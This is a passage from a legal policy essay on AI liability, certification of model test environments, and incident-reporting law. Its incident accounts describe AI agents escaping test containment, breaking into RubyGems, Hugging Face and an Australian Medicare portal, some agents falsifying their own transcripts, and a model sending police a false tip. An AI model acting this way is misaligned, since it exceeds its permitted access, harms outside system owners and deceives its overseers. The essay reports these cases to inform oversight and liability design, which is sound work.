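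Federal law can also displace state claims altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. The Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. A developer might argue that a jury creates a new obligation by finding that the company should have had a better audit. The argument is plausible because in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also barred certain lawsuits.

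Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more and displacing only the weaker ones, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues described them on 1 December. Other drafts would displace less state law. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson note. Barnes & Thornburg think Senator Blackburn's draft may preserve many general state laws through its savings clause, a provision that keeps other laws in force.

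A clause preserving common-law claims does not always protect them. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal safety law contained such a clause, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices. A developer could make the same argument if a containment rule allowed several ways of isolating a model. Congress could largely prevent that argument by stating that its containment rules are minimum standards, that they do not represent a chosen balance between safety and innovation, and that victims may still claim that a careful developer would have done more.

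## Certifying evaluation environments

A containment rule that lets developers choose how to isolate a model works only if someone checks what they chose. Certification assigns that check to an approved outside body, which assesses a developer or its test environment against a stated standard. Certification can stop a badly isolated test before anyone is hurt. It can also change what a victim recovers if a certified test goes wrong, and legislators' proposals range from no effect on liability to complete immunity.

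### Processes, models and environments

An inspector can certify how a developer works, how its model behaves, or the environment in which it tests the model.

| What the inspector certifies | What a pass means | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's processes | The company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records | Staff follow every procedure and still leave a test machine online |
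| The model | One version behaved acceptably in certain tests | The next version behaves differently |
| The evaluation environment | A model of a stated ability could not get out of these machines | A more capable model finds a flaw nobody knew about |

Auditors already certify processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and SOC 2 is a type of accountants' report on a company's security controls. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says companies may be able to reuse existing work on both under California's new audit law. An auditor using either might ask whether the developer has a policy on isolating tests, but neither specifies how to contain a hacking agent.

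Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change their models' weights almost every week. A model's certificate may therefore soon describe a version that nobody runs.

Nobody appears to certify evaluation environments yet, and there is apparently no public standard for containing AI models during tests. The general standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, covers whether a laboratory's results are reliable, not whether a model under test can break into outside systems.

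A certifier that checks only a process can miss defects in the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and inspected the factory repeatedly, but it did not test what was in the implants. It also announced its visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone when the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. Similarly, an inspector who reads an AI developer's network policy but doesn't try to get out of the network could miss a flaw in its containment.

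### What the inspector would test

An inspector of evaluation environments could do four things:

1. Put a harmless target outside the boundary and ask human hackers and a capable AI agent to reach it from inside.
2. Set off the alarms by having an agent contact a forbidden address, and time how long the staff take to respond.
3. Order the staff to stop every running copy and cancel its credentials.
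4. Arrive unannounced and compare the actual machines with the developer's description of them.

The target would have to be on a network that is itself isolated, because otherwise the inspection could cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

These checks would probably have found the open internet connection in the Irregular tests, but they might have missed the unknown software flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026. The alarm drill would have been more useful in that case, because OpenAI's staff let the run continue after a real alert in June.

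### Who writes the standard and who inspects

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could write the standard with help from developers and security researchers. California considered giving a similar job to a state commission. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have had the commission write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and both standards.

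The final law instead requires a state agency to consider existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). That may work for company processes, but an agency can't adopt an existing standard for evaluation environments if there isn't one.

Few firms have the skills to inspect these environments, and some of those that do also build them. California's companion law, AB 1405, addresses part of this conflict of interest. According to Mondaq, it bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. A firm in Irregular's position therefore couldn't audit an environment it had built. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers.

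### When a certificate should lapse

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside assessors to report on the largest developers at least every six months. If an assessor concluded that a new ability or other information had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have seven days to submit a new report.

Six months also seems a reasonable maximum term for an evaluation environment's certificate, but some events should void it immediately. These include a new connection to an outside network, the use of a much more capable model, the removal of a safeguard that the inspector assumed would stay on, and any unauthorised contact with an outside system. Routine security updates should not void the certificate, because that would give developers a reason to delay them.

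The certificate should also name the kind of model it covers. An environment that can contain a customer-service chatbot may fail to contain a model that finds new software flaws. If OpenAI had held a certificate for models with their filters on, it should have been required to get another inspection before switching the filters off.

### Who pays the inspector

Under SB 813, a company may pay the IVO that assesses it a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits. So does the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

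This rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an inspector still knows that an unhappy client can hire someone else next year. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so an inspector could lose a fifth of its business if one client leaves.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for biased pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. A regulator could do the same for AI by charging developers a levy to pay for inspectors that the regulator assigns.

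### Can a victim sue the inspector?

American courts have sometimes let injured people sue a careless certifier. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. But a victim whose only loss is the cost of cleanup would face the same economic loss problem in suing a certifier as in suing a developer.

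After PIP went into liquidation, many patients sued TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if it had evidence that they might not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. A clear inspection standard would remove some of the uncertainty about when a certifier is liable, because a court could check whether the inspector had done the required tests.

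The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from almost all claims for catastrophic harm. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. A company whose servers were destroyed in a catastrophe could not sue the assessor even for deliberate misconduct. The immunity does not cover smaller accidents, so an assessor could face more liability for a modest break-in than for a disaster.

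Inspection firms have a decent case for some protection from liability. A firm that charges $500,000 cannot insure itself against a $1 trillion loss, and may refuse the work if it is unprotected. But a firm that is immune has less reason to be careful. To keep assessors careful, the bill relies mainly on the threat of losing their licence. Commerce Department officials would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

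I would prefer to make inspectors liable for carelessness up to a multiple of their fee, and require them to insure that amount. The inspector would then have something to lose in every case, and the developer would remain liable for the rest.

### What a certificate does to the developer's incentives

Suppose a certified environment still has a 2% chance each year of letting a model out, and an escape would cost strangers $100 million. Closer monitoring would cost $300,000 a year and halve the chance of escape. It is worth buying because it would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year.

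Suppose also that the law requires proof of negligence and that victims would win 60% of the time if the certificate had no legal effect. Closer monitoring then saves the developer $600,000 a year in expected damages. The table shows what happens as the certificate's legal effect gets stronger. The percentages are invented to show the mechanism.

| Legal effect of the certificate | What victims can expect | Developer's yearly saving from monitoring | Does it buy the monitoring? |
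|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% chance of winning | $600,000 | Yes |
| Evidence of care | 50% chance | $500,000 | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | 20% chance | $200,000 | No |
| Condition of insurance | 60% chance, and the insurer pays | Up to $600,000 off the premium | Only if the insurer rewards it |
| Cap of $20 million on damages | 60% chance, up to the cap | $120,000 | No |
| Immunity | No claim | $0 | No |

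Certification can help a developer find mistakes even if the certificate has no legal effect, and customers may ask for it. If a certificate counts as evidence of care, a jury may still look beyond it, for example if a victim shows that the inspector never saw the machine that failed.

A rebuttable presumption means the court treats the developer as careful until the victim proves otherwise. Victims in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, but the presumption could also prevent a jury from inferring carelessness from the escape itself, an inference that Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would allow. The victim would need evidence from inside the company to overcome the presumption, and many victims could not afford to get it.

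When a certificate is a condition of insurance, it does not change the victim's claim, and the insurance helps ensure that there is money to pay it. The developer's incentive to take precautions beyond those the certificate requires depends on whether the insurer charges less for them.

A developer whose liability is capped gains nothing by reducing losses above the cap. If certification gives it immunity, its main financial reason to take care is to keep the certificate, so it will concentrate on whatever the inspector checks.

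Evidence of care and a presumption of care make little difference under strict liability, because the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness. They could still matter for punitive damages, or when a developer and an outside tester divide the damages between them. A developer that wanted protection from strict liability would have to ask for a cap on liability or immunity.

### How California's shield disappeared

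SB 813 began near the bottom of that table and moved almost to the top. Under an early draft, according to the law firm Pillsbury, certification by a private body was a defence to claims for injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March 2025 version as giving developers "civil immunity" for certified models. By May, the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

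Neither protection survived in SB 813 and AB 1405 as Governor Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

A Mondaq article suggests that a court might treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That is plausible if the audit went well, but an audit could also help the victim. AB 1405 requires each report to include the measures needed to fix the deficiencies the auditor found, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. If a developer had ignored a recommendation to disconnect a test machine, the report would be strong evidence of negligence.

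The law could apply to evaluation environments indirectly. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal use. If a developer promised an isolated environment in its framework, an auditor could check whether it had kept that promise. But the criteria for IVOs concern AI models "in operation", and the law does not require anyone to inspect the machines used for a test.

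Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them sooner. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories, where they would be more likely to see how a test was set up.

### Shields in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which do not by themselves take away a victim's claim. SB 3444, another Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided it published its safety protocol and transparency reports. A developer that published a careful plan and then negligently left a test machine online could escape liability for a disaster, even though nobody had inspected the machine.

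The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers a narrower immunity, for mistakes by AI products that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card describing the model and its limits, and a specification setting out how the model should behave. The developer would remain liable for recklessness or wilful misconduct. If a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, the patient could generally sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill would not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test, because no professional would have been using it for a client.

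The FRONTIER Act requires much more inspection and does not shield developers from liability. It requires assessments every six months for companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Assessors would have access to the company's systems and would examine internal use as well as releases. But they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. It is much easier to check whether an agent can reach the internet from a test machine.

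| Text | Status in December 2026 | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed September 2026; agency criteria due in 2027 | An audit is evidence, not a defence |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Introduced February 2026 and referred to committee | Immunity for catastrophic harm, with exceptions |
| RISE Act (federal) | Introduced June 2025; not passed | Immunity for some professional uses |
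| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026; not passed | None, though assessors get immunity |
| Anthropic's bill (federal) | Private draft | None in published accounts |

Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill would cover a developer only if it builds very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The framework would let evaluators publish their criticisms, subject to confidentiality rules. The evaluators would mainly review the developer's models, safeguards and risk reports, so they would not be certifying the evaluation environment either.

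The draft drew strong criticism. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

### What would happen to state law

Both federal proposals would limit what states can require. Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Critics would say the draft is too weak to justify taking that authority away.

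The FRONTIER Act would expressly bar new state requirements that developers obtain certification before training or evaluating a model, if those requirements relate to catastrophic risk. A state therefore couldn't require certified environments as a safeguard against catastrophic escapes. It might argue that it could still require them as a safeguard against ordinary break-ins, because these fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophe.

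Most claims for compensation should survive the bill. It preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law should be among them. A state law that made AI developers strictly liable would target them, but the bill reserves only disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for federal law, not damages. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that preserves all state claims for damages.

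### Ball's bargain

Ball makes the best-known argument for offering developers legal protection in exchange for certification. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee frontier developers, and each developer could choose whether to join one. If a developer joined and met a higher standard of care, victims could not bring tort claims against it for harm caused by users' misuse of its models.

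He doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. Private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and compete on cost. They could also help rival developers share safety information, which might break competition law if the developers did it alone. He wants these bodies to oversee each developer as a whole, including models it uses only internally, because rules tied to a particular model soon become outdated.

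Early versions of SB 813 had a similar structure. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill. By the time Newsom signed it, legislators had kept the private auditors but removed the protection meant to persuade developers to use them.

Under Ball's proposal, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to write ransomware that shut down a clinic, the clinic could sue the criminal but not the developer. The proposal would not have protected OpenAI in July 2026, because no user had misused its models. It is therefore better suited to releases than to escapes, unless legislators extend the protection to harm caused during tests.

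Developers could capture the private bodies that certify them, since bodies competing for developers' business may compete by being lenient. Ball expects government oversight to prevent this. One way would be to cancel the protection of every developer that a disqualified body had certified, so that careful developers would avoid lax bodies. But officials might hesitate to expose several of the country's largest technology companies to lawsuits at once.

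Legal protection also makes the certificate more valuable, which increases the temptation to satisfy the inspector without becoming safer. BSA objects to outside audits for other reasons, and argues that companies' own impact assessments and risk programmes can ensure responsible development. The Irregular tests are a good reason to doubt this, since several sophisticated companies relied on an environment whose internet connection nobody had checked. An outside inspection would have been useful there even without a promise of immunity.

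The hardest objection is that the developer accepts oversight in return for protection, while the clinic, a third party, loses its claim without having agreed to anything. Bystanders may be better off overall if certification prevents more harm than lawsuits would have compensated, as a defender of the proposal could argue. But that does not help the clinic that was harmed, particularly if nobody can find the criminal. A fair bargain would have to give the clinic another source of compensation.

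### The space-launch precedent

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulation of aircraft, which includes certification. The FAA also licenses private rocket launches, and the law on launches may be a better model for dangerous AI tests. That law combines inspection with compensation and lets bystanders keep their claims.

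A company must obtain a licence before it launches a rocket. The FAA checks, among other things, that expected public casualties are no more than one per 10,000 launches. It then calculates the "maximum probable loss", which for third parties is roughly the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance. The company must carry insurance for that amount or show that it can pay it, up to $500 million for third-party claims.

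Under a system that Congress created in 1988 and has repeatedly extended, the government may pay successful claims above the insured amount, up to a limit. The limit was originally $1.5 billion above the insured amount and rises with inflation, so it would now be more than $3 billion. The company is liable for anything beyond that. Congress must still approve the money, and the government does not cover claims resulting from a company's own wilful misconduct.

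Suppose the FAA requires $200 million of insurance and a rocket does $1 billion of damage to a town. If the victims win their claims, the insurer would pay $200 million and the government the other $800 million. The launch company, its customers and its contractors must waive most claims against one another, but the town's residents waive nothing. Ball's proposal, by contrast, removes the claims of people who never took part.

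A similar law for AI could require developers to obtain a certificate and insurance before testing a model with dangerous abilities. The regulator might require $50 million of cover for a test on physically isolated machines and $2 billion for one with a route to the internet. The difference in premiums would give developers a reason to choose isolation. The insurance would easily cover the losses from most break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, provided that the law also let victims recover cleanup costs.

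The calculation would be much harder than for a rocket. The FAA knows a rocket's planned path, how much fuel it carries and how many people live below. An agent that reaches the internet has no planned path, and nobody can calculate the size of a loss that it has a one in ten million chance of causing. The regulator would have to set rough amounts for different kinds of test and revise them after accidents. No launch accident appears to have been large enough to reach the government's layer, so the American experience is little evidence of how well the promise would work after a disaster.

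Government cover is also a subsidy. Congress introduced it partly to help American launch companies compete with government-backed foreign rivals, and the largest AI developers are much richer than those companies were. If taxpayers pay for the worst accidents, developers have less reason to prevent them. I would limit the cover to tests the government wants, such as measuring whether a model could attack a power grid, and charge developers a fee for the cover. If a developer breaks the conditions of its certificate, the government should still pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer.

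## Incident reporting when a report can be used in court

A regulator can withdraw a certificate, and a victim can claim compensation, only after learning that a model got out. Often only the developer can discover this, and any report it makes may become the best evidence against it.

### Two intrusions that came to light late

RubyGems is a public library of software written in the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May 2026 it received more than 2,000 malicious packages. Many of them made a related documentation site fetch public documents from British local government websites. The attackers also tried to steal users' credentials through a flaw that nobody discovered until July. RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

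Outside researchers identified the attackers four months later. They noticed that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed author, and that the attackers had opened 49 of the same files as OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet, for what it called "benign tasks". RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt to steal credentials had succeeded, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

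Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sees two possible explanations for why OpenAI didn't tell RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it knew and chose not to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would help only in the second case.

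In the other case, OpenAI did tell the victim, but late. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents the government gave to parliament:

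- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check.
- On 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

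OpenAI spent the four weeks before its email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian health portal stayed online with the flaw for almost three months after the break-in. The government's systems had missed the intrusion too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*.

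On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six incident reports, which did not appear to include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Security may be a good reason to delay publication until a system's owner has fixed a flaw, but not to delay telling the owner.

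### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the office, but did not report the RubyGems attack and has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why the reporting duty is so uncertain.

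The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning models set up for some use. Legislators did not adapt the definition when they added rules for the models themselves. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

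The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The voluntary code of practice also covers breaches to which a model contributed indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission enforces these rules and says it will follow the interpretation in its guidelines.

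The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so it may not cover the prototype. LawAI responds that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, just before the break-in, also took part. Once one covered model is involved, a useful report has to describe the others. An attack by unreleased models alone might therefore go unreported.

LawAI's reading fits the duty's purpose, which is to tell regulators about dangers they cannot see. But I doubt a court would readily fine a developer for failing to report something that the Act's definition appears to leave out. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by amending its guidelines, but only legislators can change the definition.

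### What American law requires

US law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. A CNA explainer from September lists the rules that may still apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A model's escape during testing that exposes no personal data and costs little would normally not have to be reported under either rule.

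California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The RubyGems and Medicare incidents would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face breach might qualify as deception, because some agents falsified their own transcripts, but OpenAI could dispute that this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definition.

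Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would set a lower threshold. He introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reportable incidents would include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one was hurt. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that the Commerce Department would choose which models to cover and have 48 hours to send the most serious reports to congressional leaders.

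| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force | Introduced; not passed |
| Trigger | Injury, catastrophe or some deception | Much the same | "Serious incident" | Dangerous behaviour or abilities; stolen weights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | No undue delay; five days for cyber breaches under the code | Seven days |
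| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Commerce Department |
| What the public gets | Yearly summary | Yearly report | No routine publication | Not specified by the sponsor, who promises protection for sensitive information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the sponsor's summary |
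| Covers a test escape with little damage? | Usually not | Usually not | Uncertain | Probably, if the model evaded oversight |

If these deadlines had applied in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed all of them. Counting from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August, the European code's on 17 August, the federal bill's on 19 August and California's on 27 August. But the reports would not have gone to the Australian government under any of these rules.

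The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September and would bring the New York and California frontier safety laws under federal control. A weak federal trigger for reporting could therefore replace a state trigger that legislators were about to strengthen.

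### A better trigger

The best definition so far is in voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that an incident counts whether or not it affects an outsider, and that the guidance has a separate category for near misses. The definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and the other two if the agents exceeded the limits OpenAI had set.

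LawAI wants California to make similar events reportable, including any autonomous cyberattack and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls. Such events are easier to recognise than a "materially increased" risk. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the prototype's training exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even when a developer reports an incident, California could currently learn little from the report. LawAI points out that it need only include the incident's date, a brief description, the reason it must be reported and whether the model was in internal use.

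Deadlines that run from discovery also allow long delays when a developer is slow to notice an incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. It may have reported quickly after noticing, but the police still had the false tip on file for more than two months. LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting by not looking.

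A deadline also does not guarantee a prompt report. Services Australia, the victim of the Medicare breach, must tell the privacy regulator about serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that over seven years, the agency sent 117 of its 165 notifications (71%) 50 or more days after it learned of the breach.

In November, Australia's government accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty and set no start date. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry it would support mandatory reporting.

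### What a victim can obtain

None of the four texts in the table appears to require the developer to tell the victim. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, so RubyGems could not have obtained one by asking the state. LawAI's proposed amendments would let officials publish anonymised findings and warn other developers about a shared vulnerability, but do not include notice to victims.

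If a victim knows whom to sue, a court can order the developer to hand over logs and internal messages. It can usually order the developer to hand over its copy of the report too, because an exemption from public records requests doesn't by itself keep a document out of a lawsuit. A victim who doesn't know whom to sue must first trace the agent, which can be slow or impossible without the developer's help.

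Ordinary negligence law imposes a limited duty to warn. Under the Third Restatement, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce it, even if the conduct was not careless. That could require a developer to warn a hospital that an agent had altered its drug records. It probably wouldn't require a warning to RubyGems, because the risk there was stolen credentials rather than physical harm.

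A statute could fill the gap by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters without permission. The notice would have to include the developer's name, when the model entered, what it accessed and how it got in. The developer would also have to preserve the logs. The statute should also specify how to deliver the notice, because in the Medicare case OpenAI's notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

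### Why a developer might not look or tell

The October guidance asks developers to reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write a report on the lessons. Hoefer observes that such a report may show exactly what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which makes it as useful to a claimant as to other engineers.

That gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, which is why Ramakrishnan wants prior regulation. He thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem. It arises under both strict liability and negligence, the rule he prefers, though the two rules give developers reasons to hide different things.

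Suppose an agent causes $10 million of recoverable harm, and the victim has a 10% chance of tracing the harm to the developer if the developer says nothing. Under negligence, a victim who knows only the developer's name has a 30% chance of proving carelessness. A full explanation of what went wrong raises that chance to 60%. Under strict liability, a victim who can identify the developer always wins.

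| What the developer does | Expected damages under negligence | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $0.3m | $1m |
| Admits that the agent was its own | $3m | $10m |
| Admits it and explains what went wrong | $6m | $10m |

Once a developer has admitted that its agent was involved, explaining fully what happened costs it another $3 million under negligence but nothing more under strict liability. Strict liability therefore makes it easier to be candid about fault. But it also gives the developer a stronger reason to hide its agent's involvement, because the admission itself costs $9 million, compared with $2.7 million under negligence.

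Which effect matters more depends on whether the victim already knows who did it. After OpenAI had named itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach, strict liability would have removed one reason to hold back the details. In the RubyGems case, it would have added a reason to stay silent. I think the second effect is more worrying, because many victims of an AI agent won't notice the intrusion, let alone trace it.

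In a 2012 paper on product risks, Polinsky and Shavell found that requiring firms to disclose what they learn about risks can lead them to investigate less, because they would have to reveal any bad findings. In their model, strict liability removes this problem, since a firm pays for the harm whether or not it discloses the risk. But this result depends on victims being able to identify the firm. People who buy a ladder know who made it, whereas RubyGems did not know which firm was responsible.

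Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to find the cause of one accident so that it can avoid paying for the next. That incentive shrinks too if victims seldom trace the agent to its developer. If they have a 10% chance of tracing it, preventing another $10 million accident saves the developer only $1 million in expected damages.

Developers have disclosed a good deal despite these incentives. OpenAI's search for misaligned behaviour uncovered the Medicare breach, and Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Developers care about their reputation and their relations with regulators. But they currently face no strict liability for escapes and few claims for damages, so their candour is weak evidence of what they would disclose if each report could cost them millions.

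### Confidential reporting in aviation

LawAI suggests protecting developers that report incidents, as aviation protects people who report them. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except when the reports concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or licence suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately and must have had no violation in the previous five years.

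NASA has received more than two million reports through its aviation reporting scheme, which suggests that aviation workers trust it. The number of reports does not show how many accidents the scheme has prevented, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

The immunity takes little from victims, because it covers only government penalties and they can still sue for damages. A report without names is useless as evidence, but the family of someone killed in a crash already knows which airline was involved. The owner of a hacked server, however, may not know about the intrusion. An AI scheme could safely copy the immunity from penalties, but if it also copied the anonymity, some victims would never learn whom to sue.

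An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended something similar for AI companies. Regulators could not base penalties on information that a company had to report, but they could still investigate independently, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions no protection against victims' claims. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says Australia's proposed standards are also expected to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

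The European code already provides that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This takes almost nothing away from victims, who can still use the facts in the report if they obtain it. For the same reason, it does little to reassure a developer that fears a damages claim.

### Privileges for investigations and repairs

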